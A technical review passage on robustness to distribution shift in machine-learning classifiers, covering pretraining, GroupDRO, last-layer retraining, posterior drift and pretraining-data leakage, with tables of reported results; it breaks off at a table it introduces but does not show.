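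Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from pretraining in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They created spurious correlations, rare attribute values, unseen values and combinations of these in five datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy across all the shifts from 62.4% to 81.5%. All 20 training methods in the comparison improved, and Jeon and colleagues report gains for every type of shift, including spurious correlation.

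Jeon and colleagues' results also support part of the rule. Spurious correlation remained the hardest shift. Whenever it was present, most fine-tuned models, even pretrained ones, did worse than zero-shot models such as CLIP. Under the other shifts, most models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned did better than the zero-shot ones. This would be expected if fine-tuning on biased data teaches a pretrained model the bias. The study did not calculate effective robustness, so its reported gains do not contradict the finding that effective robustness stays near zero.

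*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models pretrained on real, synthetic or mixed tables of data. On all three datasets tested, the models pretrained on real tables did best on both ordinary and shifted data. But their average drop in AUC under shift, 0.019, was the largest of the three groups, so their advantage on shifted data came from their higher performance on ordinary data.

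Moving along the line can even lower accuracy under shift, because some lines slope downwards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set, even though models with higher ordinary accuracy did better on the test set as a whole. On such images, a pretrained model with zero effective robustness would make more mistakes than a model trained from scratch that has lower ordinary accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the slope.

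Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts with a strong upward line, since effective robustness means little without one. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, prove that the line disappears when a shift changes spurious correlations enough to expose a model's reliance on them. They find that most leading benchmarks still show the line and so do not test for this reliance. Effective robustness is therefore least useful for the most harmful biases, and the evidence for the rule comes mainly from milder ones. For example, when Cohen-Wang and colleagues made their rare classes even rarer, the line became too weak to make the results informative.

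Which models seem more robust also depends on the choice of ordinary test set. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP models seemed more robust to the shift to ImageNet-V2 when the ordinary test set came from ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it came from YFCC. Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy under shift from accuracy on both ordinary test sets. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, using both reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.91 to 0.56 points.

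The problem is smaller in the experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned every pretrained model on the same distribution as the ordinary test set. It remains because the pretrained models had also learned from other images, and nobody measured their accuracy on those.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) supports the rule more directly. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new image is most probable. On CelebA, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better than an ordinary classifier trained from scratch, but it did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness to a generative classifier with no pretraining. The ResNet-50 had seen 1.2 million extra labelled images, so a lack of data was not its main problem.

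### Rare examples inside the support

Tu and colleagues' experiments with language models seem to contradict the rule. The shift from MultiNLI to HANS is in-support, because the training data contain exceptions to the word-overlap heuristic, yet pretraining raised accuracy on HANS. Higher accuracy on MultiNLI does not seem to explain this gain. ESIM, an older network without pretraining, was ten points more accurate on MultiNLI than BERT trained from scratch, but no more accurate on HANS. If HANS accuracy stayed flat as MultiNLI accuracy rose further, the pretrained models would be about 12 to 27 points above that trend, though two models are too few to establish one.

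Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns, because its benefit almost vanished when they removed the exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same result in opposite terms, regarding learning from a handful of exceptions as a kind of extrapolation. They compare it to their experiment with 90% class-specific tints, and expect pretraining to give only limited help in such cases, without removing the underlying bias.

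The disagreement is mostly about the word "extrapolation", but it shows a gap in the rule. An input is inside the support if it can occur in training, but how much a network learns about it depends on how often it does. A group with five training examples is inside the support, yet a network trained from scratch may learn no more about it than about a group with none. Pretraining reduces the number of examples needed, so it can help a rare group even if it does nothing for a common one.

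The same gap limits what the results of Jeon and colleagues show about in-support shifts. Only 1% of the images in their spuriously correlated training sets were exceptions to the correlation, so the 227 CelebA images would include about two exceptions and the 65 images of coloured shapes fewer than one. Such a shift counts as in-support, but the training set has few or no exceptions to learn from. A similar shortage may explain the gains from better backbones on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 images. The number of training examples in a group is therefore a better guide to whether pretraining can help than whether the group occurs at all.

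### From a linear model to a network

The theorem cannot apply literally to image networks. It implies that pretraining has no effect on inputs within the span of the training data, so pretraining should not improve ordinary test accuracy, but it regularly does. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images also probably vary in every direction of the input space, which has 150,528 dimensions for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. If so, no direction is perpendicular to all the training data, and training would leave no component of the starting weights unchanged.

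In a fully connected network, the gradient argument still holds for the first layer, because each change to its weights is a combination of training inputs. But the later layers also change, and they determine how the network uses what the first layer preserves. Pretraining also changes the features of familiar inputs, which can make the core feature easier to learn than the spurious one. The theorem excludes this effect by assuming the inputs are fixed.

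Changing pretrained features can improve performance under distribution shift, so preserving the initial weights is not the whole benefit of pretraining. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways to fine-tune. Averaged over six training domains, full fine-tuning did best on new domains, with a score of 73%, and linear probes, which train only the last layer, did worst, with 61%. These scores do not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so they do not show which approach had greater effective robustness.

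The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which is false if the model can classify every training example correctly. In the two-dimensional example, removing the label noise would let the first weight grow indefinitely. The pretrained second weight would stay at 1.5, but once the first weight passed 3, the test input's score would become negative and the pretrained model would misclassify it too.

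Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, observed a similar decline in real networks. Models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. The fully fine-tuned models of Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept much of their effective robustness on sketches, so this loss does not happen under every shift. The type of shift thus determines whether pretraining can add effective robustness, and the length and strength of fine-tuning affect how much of it remains.

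## When do specialised methods beat plain training?

Specialised methods most clearly outperform ERM when the training data are biased and engineers know each example's group. On CelebA, GroupDRO can more than double ERM's worst-group accuracy, whereas in domain generalisation, leads as large as the eight points on fault diagnosis are rare. Plain training also does worse when the correct label depends on the domain. In both cases the better model usually has information that ERM lacks, so a higher score does not by itself show that the algorithm is better.

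### Why extra weight stops working

Multiplying a rare group's loss by a larger weight works only while the network still makes errors on that group. In a linear classifier, an example changes the model in proportion to its weight times its error, $v_i(p_i - y_i)$. If each image of a waterbird on land gets 21 times its natural weight, this product is 18.9 when the error is 0.9, but only 0.021 once the network has memorised the image and the error is 0.001. GroupDRO has the same weakness, because when every example has zero loss, so does the worst group.

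Sagawa and colleagues showed the problem by fine-tuning pretrained networks until they classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. They then retrained the networks with stronger regularisation. In one version, they raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. In the other, they stopped training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

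| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A regularised network cannot fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of the worst training group correctly, while GroupDRO classified 97.5% correctly. Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on both image datasets, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and relied on the background or on gender. For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help GroupDRO, but early stopping did.

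The zero-loss argument does not explain every result. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO was 17 points better than ERM even with standard settings, although both networks fitted all the training images. In practice the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so training on the two objectives can still produce different networks.

Even regularised networks are less accurate on small groups in testing than in training. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training still favours the small group when the two training losses are equal.

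GroupDRO's best result is higher than ERM's best by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. However, GroupDRO had a group label for every training example in this comparison, while ERM had none. When Liu and colleagues used the same labels to balance ERM's batches by group on Waterbirds, GroupDRO's average lead was 5.5 points. Much of its advantage on that dataset therefore probably comes from the labels.

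### Balancing the groups

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, then trains by ERM. It uses the same group labels but doesn't need a new objective. Unlike reweighting, it can help even if the network fits every remaining example.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Idrissi and colleagues that found subsampling to be a strong baseline on some benchmarks. In the CelebA experiment by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, subsampling reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, within four points of GroupDRO's best result in the table, though the networks were different.

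The drawback is that it discards more than 95% of the training images on both CelebA and Waterbirds. Pretraining makes such small datasets more useful, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with their 64 edited photographs.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another remedy keeps all the data for learning features and uses balanced data only for the final classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as deep feature reweighting, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues later adapted for FMoW. Izmailov and colleagues describe these steps:

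1. Train the whole network by ERM on the biased data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the network's features for a set of held-out examples with group labels.
3. Draw a subset with equal numbers from every group and fit a logistic regression to the features.
4. Repeat the third step ten times with different subsets and average the weights.

Suppose the network computes a background feature $b$ and a bird feature $c$, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and its last layer gives the score $2b + c$. A waterbird on land has a score of $-2 + 1 = -1$, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. The new logistic regression uses the same features but is fitted to balanced data, where the background is unrelated to the label, so it gives $b$ a weight close to zero. The score is then about $c$, and the prediction is correct.

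With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. GroupDRO with early stopping reached 90.6%. Last-layer retraining needs no group labels for the training set, but it trains on the labelled validation set, which GroupDRO uses only for tuning. Last-layer retraining can therefore match GroupDRO with less compute, but these results don't show which method makes better use of the same labels.

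### Better features or a better last layer?

GroupDRO might succeed because it learns better features or because it uses ordinary features better. To distinguish these explanations, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of every network on the same balanced data. Better features should have preserved GroupDRO's lead over ERM, but the lead did not survive, which suggests that GroupDRO uses ordinary features better.

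Once every network had a retrained last layer, no applicable specialised method beat plain training (ERM) by more than one or two points across six image and text datasets. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO scored 90.0%, about one point below ERM. ERM used shared hyperparameters, while GroupDRO's were chosen by searching for the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

Retraining the last layer also did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, evidently because that layer was already close to optimal. The exception was FMoW, where the validation images are more recent than the training images, so retraining also adapts the classifier to later years. When GroupDRO networks had trained for too long and did badly on the worst group, retraining restored much of their accuracy. Their learned features still contained information about the core feature, but the last layer was no longer weighting it well.

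The same test helps explain the effect of strong regularisation. On CelebA, ERM with no penalty on large weights had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after last-layer retraining. The penalty had improved how the network used its features but not the features themselves.

The backbone made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of FMoW and a set of chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

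They also retrained the last layer of pretrained networks that had not been trained on the task's training images. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, pretrained here on the larger ImageNet. The CelebA row gives the best result in each column. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and backbone | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 92.9 |
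| Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| CelebA, best backbone | 88.3 | 92.2 |

Pretrained models already had most of the features useful for Waterbirds before fine-tuning, which is unsurprising because the larger ImageNet has many of the same birds among its classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of whether a method learns good features. A ResNet-50 trained from random initial weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or FMoW, even after last-layer retraining, but was only somewhat worse than the pretrained versions on CelebA.

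A strong backbone can sometimes replace a specialised method. On Waterbirds, one version of ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% with ERM alone, close to GroupDRO's result with the smaller ResNet-50. On CelebA, however, the best of the 78 models reached only 51% with ERM alone, so even good features did not stop the last layer from relying on gender. Balanced data with group labels made up most of the shortfall.

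### When the core feature is only weakly learned

Last-layer retraining can use only the features the network has already learned. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse this limit in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using a small convolutional network that starts from random weights. Each input contains a core feature, which disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every domain, and a spurious feature, which disagrees with probability $\beta_e$ in domain $e$.

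ERM learns both the core and the spurious feature. When the weights are close to zero, the weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to that feature's average agreement with the label, which is $1 - 2\alpha$ for the core feature. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.25, while $\beta_e$ is 0.1 in one domain and 0.2 in the other, so the average agreement is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.7 for the spurious feature. If $\alpha$ were 0.45, the core feature's agreement would be 0.1, and its weight would at first grow a seventh as fast as the spurious feature's. For a simplified version of the network, Chen and colleagues prove that a spurious feature more strongly correlated with the label grows faster than the core feature throughout training, while the core feature keeps growing too.

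They also prove that the network does not learn new features from the IRM penalty. One reason is that the penalty measures how scaling the outputs affects the loss, and scaling has no effect on outputs of zero. A network with small random weights has outputs near zero, so its penalty is already small before it has learned anything, and weighting the penalty heavily can keep the outputs near zero.

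In practice, researchers first train by ERM on the task's own data and then switch on the penalty. In experiments on a version of Colored MNIST, the final accuracy of IRM and similar methods depended heavily on how long this first stage lasted. If ERM had learned a core feature poorly, this still limited performance after the first stage.

Chen and colleagues propose a method, FeAT, to strengthen such features before any correction. It repeatedly splits the training data into examples the current network gets right and examples it gets wrong. It then trains on the wrong ones to add features, while keeping the loss low on the others to preserve the features already learned. They report better results on Colored MNIST and six WILDS datasets when they combine FeAT with several specialised methods.

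Chen and colleagues' theory is compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that ERM's features are good enough, because the main comparison behind that finding used pretrained networks, which had already partly learned the core feature. The theory would also predict the poor results that Izmailov and colleagues got on Waterbirds and FMoW with random initial weights. The choice of correction therefore matters less once the backbone represents the core feature well. Until then, a method that only adjusts the last layer may have little information about that feature to use.

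### Corrections with eight minority images

Few comparisons cover the difficult case of no pretraining and almost no minority data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this case with a randomly initialised ResNet-18. They made two versions of each of four image datasets, with 800 training images, eight in each minority group, and two validation images per minority group. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had at least 93 training images in each group.

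They trained one network per dataset by ERM, then applied five corrections to it. Besides last-layer retraining and GroupDRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.
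- CFKD uses an image generator to alter each image until the network changes its prediction. If an expert judges that the correct label has not changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

The table averages the results over all nine datasets. Average group accuracy gives every group equal weight.

| Correction | Extra information | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
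|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | None | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO | Group labels | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | Expert judgements | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and it needed no group labels. However, its "expert" was another network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data with equal groups. This network supplied knowledge of the core feature that no other method received, so CFKD's lead cannot be attributed to its algorithm alone. A human expert could replace the network, but would have to judge thousands of generated images.

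The comparison between RR-ClArC and GroupDRO is fairer because both used the same group labels. RR-ClArC's lead of about eight points in average group accuracy suggests that its algorithm is better when minority data are this scarce. But its results varied greatly with its hyperparameters, and two validation images per minority group are too few to choose them reliably.

The experiment also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. GroupDRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it usually began with one that had already fitted its training data, when the group losses provide little training signal. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that no method had additional data. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly. On the follicles, where last-layer retraining had more images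 and the network had not fitted them all, it raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method. The study therefore suggests caution when minority groups are very small, but it does not overturn the good results with pretrained networks and held-out data.

### What if nobody knows the groups?

Group labels are often unavailable, so Delzer and Bender also tried to infer them with SpRAy, which clusters images by the parts that influenced the network's prediction. SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, and on one version of CelebA only 20% of the images it assigned to a minority group belonged there. On the follicles, inferred labels lowered the average group accuracy of last-layer retraining from 82.7% to 76.1% and GroupDRO's from 79.2% to 73.5%.

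Other methods avoid group labels in training but still use them to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training, as memorisation-aware training did in its main comparison. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, instead selected models without group labels, using accuracy on the worst class. On records of heart patients, JTT and AFR, which give more weight to examples that an ERM model handles badly, could perform substantially worse than ERM. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ERM.

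Incomplete labels can also undermine GroupDRO. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group such that, if it is left out of the objective, either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some optimal GroupDRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

MARLA starts from an ERM model and slightly corrects its output along the feature directions where errors concentrate. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records and by 0.9 points on the heart patients. It had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Since ERM and MARLA had the same label information, these gains are evidence for the algorithm itself, though its designers reported them.

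### When the correct label depends on the domain

All these corrections assume that one classifier could be right for everyone. Suppose two equally common groups of people judge the sentence "Not bad at all". In one group 90% call it positive, and in the other only 20% do. Overall, 55% call it positive, so a model given only the sentence should answer "positive" and will be right 55% of the time. A model also given the group can answer "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, and will be right 85% of the time. More data or a better backbone cannot close this gap, because both groups read the same sentence.

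Knowing the domain helps only when it changes the best answer. If 60% of the second group called the sentence positive, the groups would still differ, but both models would answer "positive" every time and be right 75% of the time.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove a general version of this. Posterior drift means that the probability of a label given the input differs between domains. Let $\gamma$ be a lower bound on how much more probable the best label is than the second best, once the model has the domain information. Let $\varepsilon$ be a lower bound on the probability that two independent draws of that information for the same input lead to different best labels. Then

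$$R_{\text{pooled}} - R_{\text{informed}} \geq \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

where each $R$ is the lowest error rate that any model with that information could achieve. In the example, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 15 points. The actual gap is 30.

If a single classifier is best in every domain, the gap is zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is true of most image benchmarks, since a dog is still a dog whether sketched or photographed, and that this explains why ERM is hard to beat on them.

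Domain-informed ERM, the proposed alternative to pooled ERM, is still plain training. It minimises the same average loss, but the model also receives a description of the domain as input during both training and testing. IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO use domain labels only during training, so at test time their models cannot give different answers to the same sentence in different domains.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 59,235 sentences that 1,481 annotators had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The domain information was a profile of the annotator, including age, income and politics. Fine-tuned BERT reached 49.1% with both pooled ERM and GroupDRO, 48.4% with CORAL and 48.1% with IRM. Domain-informed ERM reached 90.5%.

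An annotator's profile helps little unless the model can learn how it interacts with the sentence. When Zhu and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features and the profile, the profile added less than one point. A linear classifier can learn that some people give higher ratings in general, but not that they read particular sentences differently. A small nonlinear network gained between 23 and 30 points from the same information. But part of that gain may not carry over to new people. The profile's twelve fields can come close to identifying an individual, so if the same annotators appear in training and testing, the network could learn their personal habits.

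The gain was much smaller on Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict a star rating and the test reviewers don't appear in the training data. Giving the model twenty other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. Pooled ERM's accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

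PACS served as a control with little or no posterior drift. Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed image features and gave the informed version each picture's style (photo, painting, cartoon or sketch). This raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with the smallest CLIP model and made no difference with the largest, which scored 98.6%. The gain was 1.4 points with the smallest DINOv2 model and 0.3 with the largest. Style information can therefore help a limited classifier even when the correct label does not depend on style, but better features reduce that benefit. Because PACS has so little posterior drift, these results do not show that a large backbone can overcome it.

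## Were the test domains already in the pretraining data?

Researchers who test domain generalisation on PACS rarely check whether the backbone's pretraining data contained the style they hold out, such as sketches. If the backbone was pretrained on millions of sketches, its accuracy on the test sketches does not measure generalisation to an unseen domain. The ranking of methods may also be misleading, because a method that preserves the backbone's pretrained features for sketches could beat one that learns more from the training domains.

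How far this objection applies depends on the backbone. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drawings, paintings and other renditions make up only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, but 8% to 14% (at least 16 million images) of LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images. The objection therefore mainly concerns photographic test domains when the backbone was trained on ImageNet, but extends to the drawn and painted styles in PACS and DomainNet when it was trained on web images, as CLIP was.

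### Freezing the pretrained layers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this leak in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by comparing linear probes, which can use only the pretrained features, with full fine-tuning. Both used ERM and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain.

| Test domain | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
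|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, photographs | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| DomainNet, quick line drawings | 3.4 | 12.6 |

On photographs, learning from the training domains did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Yu and colleagues then froze one, two or three of the network's four blocks of layers. In the four test domains they plotted, accuracy rose with the number of frozen blocks. Three of those domains consist of photographs and the fourth of Office-Home's art images, so the trend is not general. On the sketches in PACS, freezing all the features lowered accuracy by 31 points.

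Similarity to ImageNet largely explains where the probe did well. On PACS, its relative shortfall grew from 17% on art to 33% on cartoons and 41% on sketches. By a standard measure, the domains' images also differ increasingly from ImageNet's in that order. This fits a leak of the test domains into the pretraining data, but fine-tuning can also damage features that would have transferred well, which would produce much the same pattern.

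Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised backbones, arguing that they leak less information about the test domains. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised ResNet-50, fine-tuning beat the linear probe on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. This is weak evidence of less leakage, because a self-supervised network still learns from ImageNet's images, and its features may be harder for a linear classifier to use.

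### Does ERM's rank change?

If the leak distorts comparisons between methods, their ranking should change with the starting weights. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods on five datasets, and ERM ranked sixth with both the supervised ResNet-50 and MoCo-v2, and fifth with a self-supervised vision transformer.

Other methods changed rank more. RSC rose from seventh to second with both self-supervised networks, while Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth with one and sixth with the other. But these changes in rank exaggerate the differences between methods, since with the vision transformer only 0.2 points separate the second method from the sixth. SagNet, which reduces a network's reliance on style, fell from fourth to ninth with MoCo-v2, but part of that drop appears to come from a copying error. Its detailed results on Office-Home average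 61.2%, not the 59.2% in the summary, and the higher figure would put it seventh.

Yu and colleagues also trained the ten methods from random weights on the two largest datasets. This lets us see whether pretraining replaces the benefit of other methods, which the comparisons by Wiles and colleagues and by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could not show. One of the datasets was the public part of NICO++, which has photographs in 60 classes and six domains, such as grass, water and dim light. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on unseen domains. SWAD averages the network's weights over part of training.

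| Initial weights | ERM | CORAL | Mixup | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.1 | 48.9 | 58.8 | 55.3 |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 77.5 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 80.2 |

Mixup beats ERM by 9.7 points when training starts from random weights but by only 1.4 with supervised pretraining, and SWAD's lead falls from 6.2 to 2.7. Pretraining therefore seems to correct many of the errors that these two methods would otherwise correct. Pretraining does not explain why ERM stays close to CORAL, however, because CORAL trails ERM slightly from random weights and leads it only with pretrained ones. On DomainNet, CORAL was 2.0 points behind ERM from random weights and 1.9 ahead with MoCo-v2 pretraining.

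Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the runs from random weights were longer and the supervised runs followed DomainBed's protocol, with a single test domain. Mixup's large gain may be specific to this dataset, since on DomainNet it led ERM by only 1.2 points when both were trained from random weights.

An earlier experiment supports the result for CORAL. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, introduced the full dataset, with 80 classes and about 232,000 photographs. They suspected that ImageNet's varied backgrounds reveal information about the test domains, so they reran several methods from random weights. When they trained on six domains and tested on four others (sand, winter, outdoor and dark), ERM's accuracy fell from 77.6% with ImageNet weights to 54.0% without them, and CORAL's lead over ERM fell from 1.6 points to 0.3. With a second choice of domains, the lead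 fell from 1.5 points to almost zero.

Nine methods have results under both conditions. With the first choice of domains, ERM ranked eighth of the nine both times, while SagNet rose from last to second. With the second choice, ERM fell from sixth to seventh. Zhang and colleagues could not get valid results from IRM without pretraining. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent, but both indicate that a leak from ImageNet is not the reason ERM keeps up with specialised methods.

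The 24-point drop in ERM's accuracy without pretraining does not measure the leak alone, because the network also loses general features that would help in any domain. Isolating the leak requires keeping the pretraining and removing only the test style from the pretraining data.

### Training CLIP without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP. Several of them had earlier removed the training images that most resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the network could still learn the style from other pictures. This time they removed the style itself, in four steps:

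1. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, then set strict thresholds, so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a style really belonged to it. To detect renditions, they used the density-ratio method with which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had split test sets.
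3. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection and discarded every uncertain image. This left 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions.
4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way. In samples of 1,000 images, 111 of DomainNet's "real" pictures were renditions, and 101 of its paintings were natural images.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested it zero-shot on the cleaned ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

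| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most of the rendition test sets, the CLIP model trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on an equally large random sample, though it was no less accurate on natural images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs did not close the gap. CLIP still learned something that transfers to renditions, because 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes.

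Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On new collections of natural images, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data, but on renditions it was much less robust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found high effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, but the models pretrained on web images had probably already learned from many sketches, so part of what looked like extrapolation may have been familiarity with the style.

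Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the best mixture of styles, keeping the total number of images fixed. They report the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption. Only 1:1 fits both. When they added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models trained on larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. One would expect this if natural images teach features that renditions share.

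The experiment covers only zero-shot use. In domain generalisation, a model is also fine-tuned, often on related styles. For example, a network tested on the sketches in PACS has been fine-tuned on the cartoons and art in the same dataset. Leaving a style out of the pretraining data may therefore matter less than the table suggests.

### Alignment between images and labels

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied models after fine-tuning. Their backbone was a CLIP vision transformer pretrained on 400 million LAION images, and in that collection they found exact duplicates of some test images. Yet the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify it correctly. They found a better predictor in the alignment score,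 which measures how closely the pretrained model already associates an image $x$ with its correct label $y$:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{f_I(x) \cdot f_T(y)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(y)\|}$$

Here $f_I(x)$ is the image encoder's vector for the image, and $f_T(y)$ is the text encoder's vector for a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on images with the highest scores but could be almost zero on those with the lowest.

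Teterwak and colleagues used the score to split the test images of five DomainBed datasets into well aligned (above 0.21) and poorly aligned (below 0.21). They discarded images with scores under 0.15 because many had wrong labels, and images with scores over 0.40 because they often contained the label as written text. The 0.15 cut-off removed 12.4% of VLCS, 7.6% of DomainNet and between 0.2% and 3.1% of the other datasets.

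However, many of the discarded images had correct labels. In VLCS, at most a third of the labels were wrong in any range of scores below 0.15, and only 9% were wrong between 0.10 and 0.15. Some wrong labels also remained among the poorly aligned images. Of the images checked with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, 11% in DomainNet and 23% in Terra Incognita had wrong labels.

Every method started from the same backbone and trained on the complete training domains, so the split affected only testing. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. The last column includes the discarded images.

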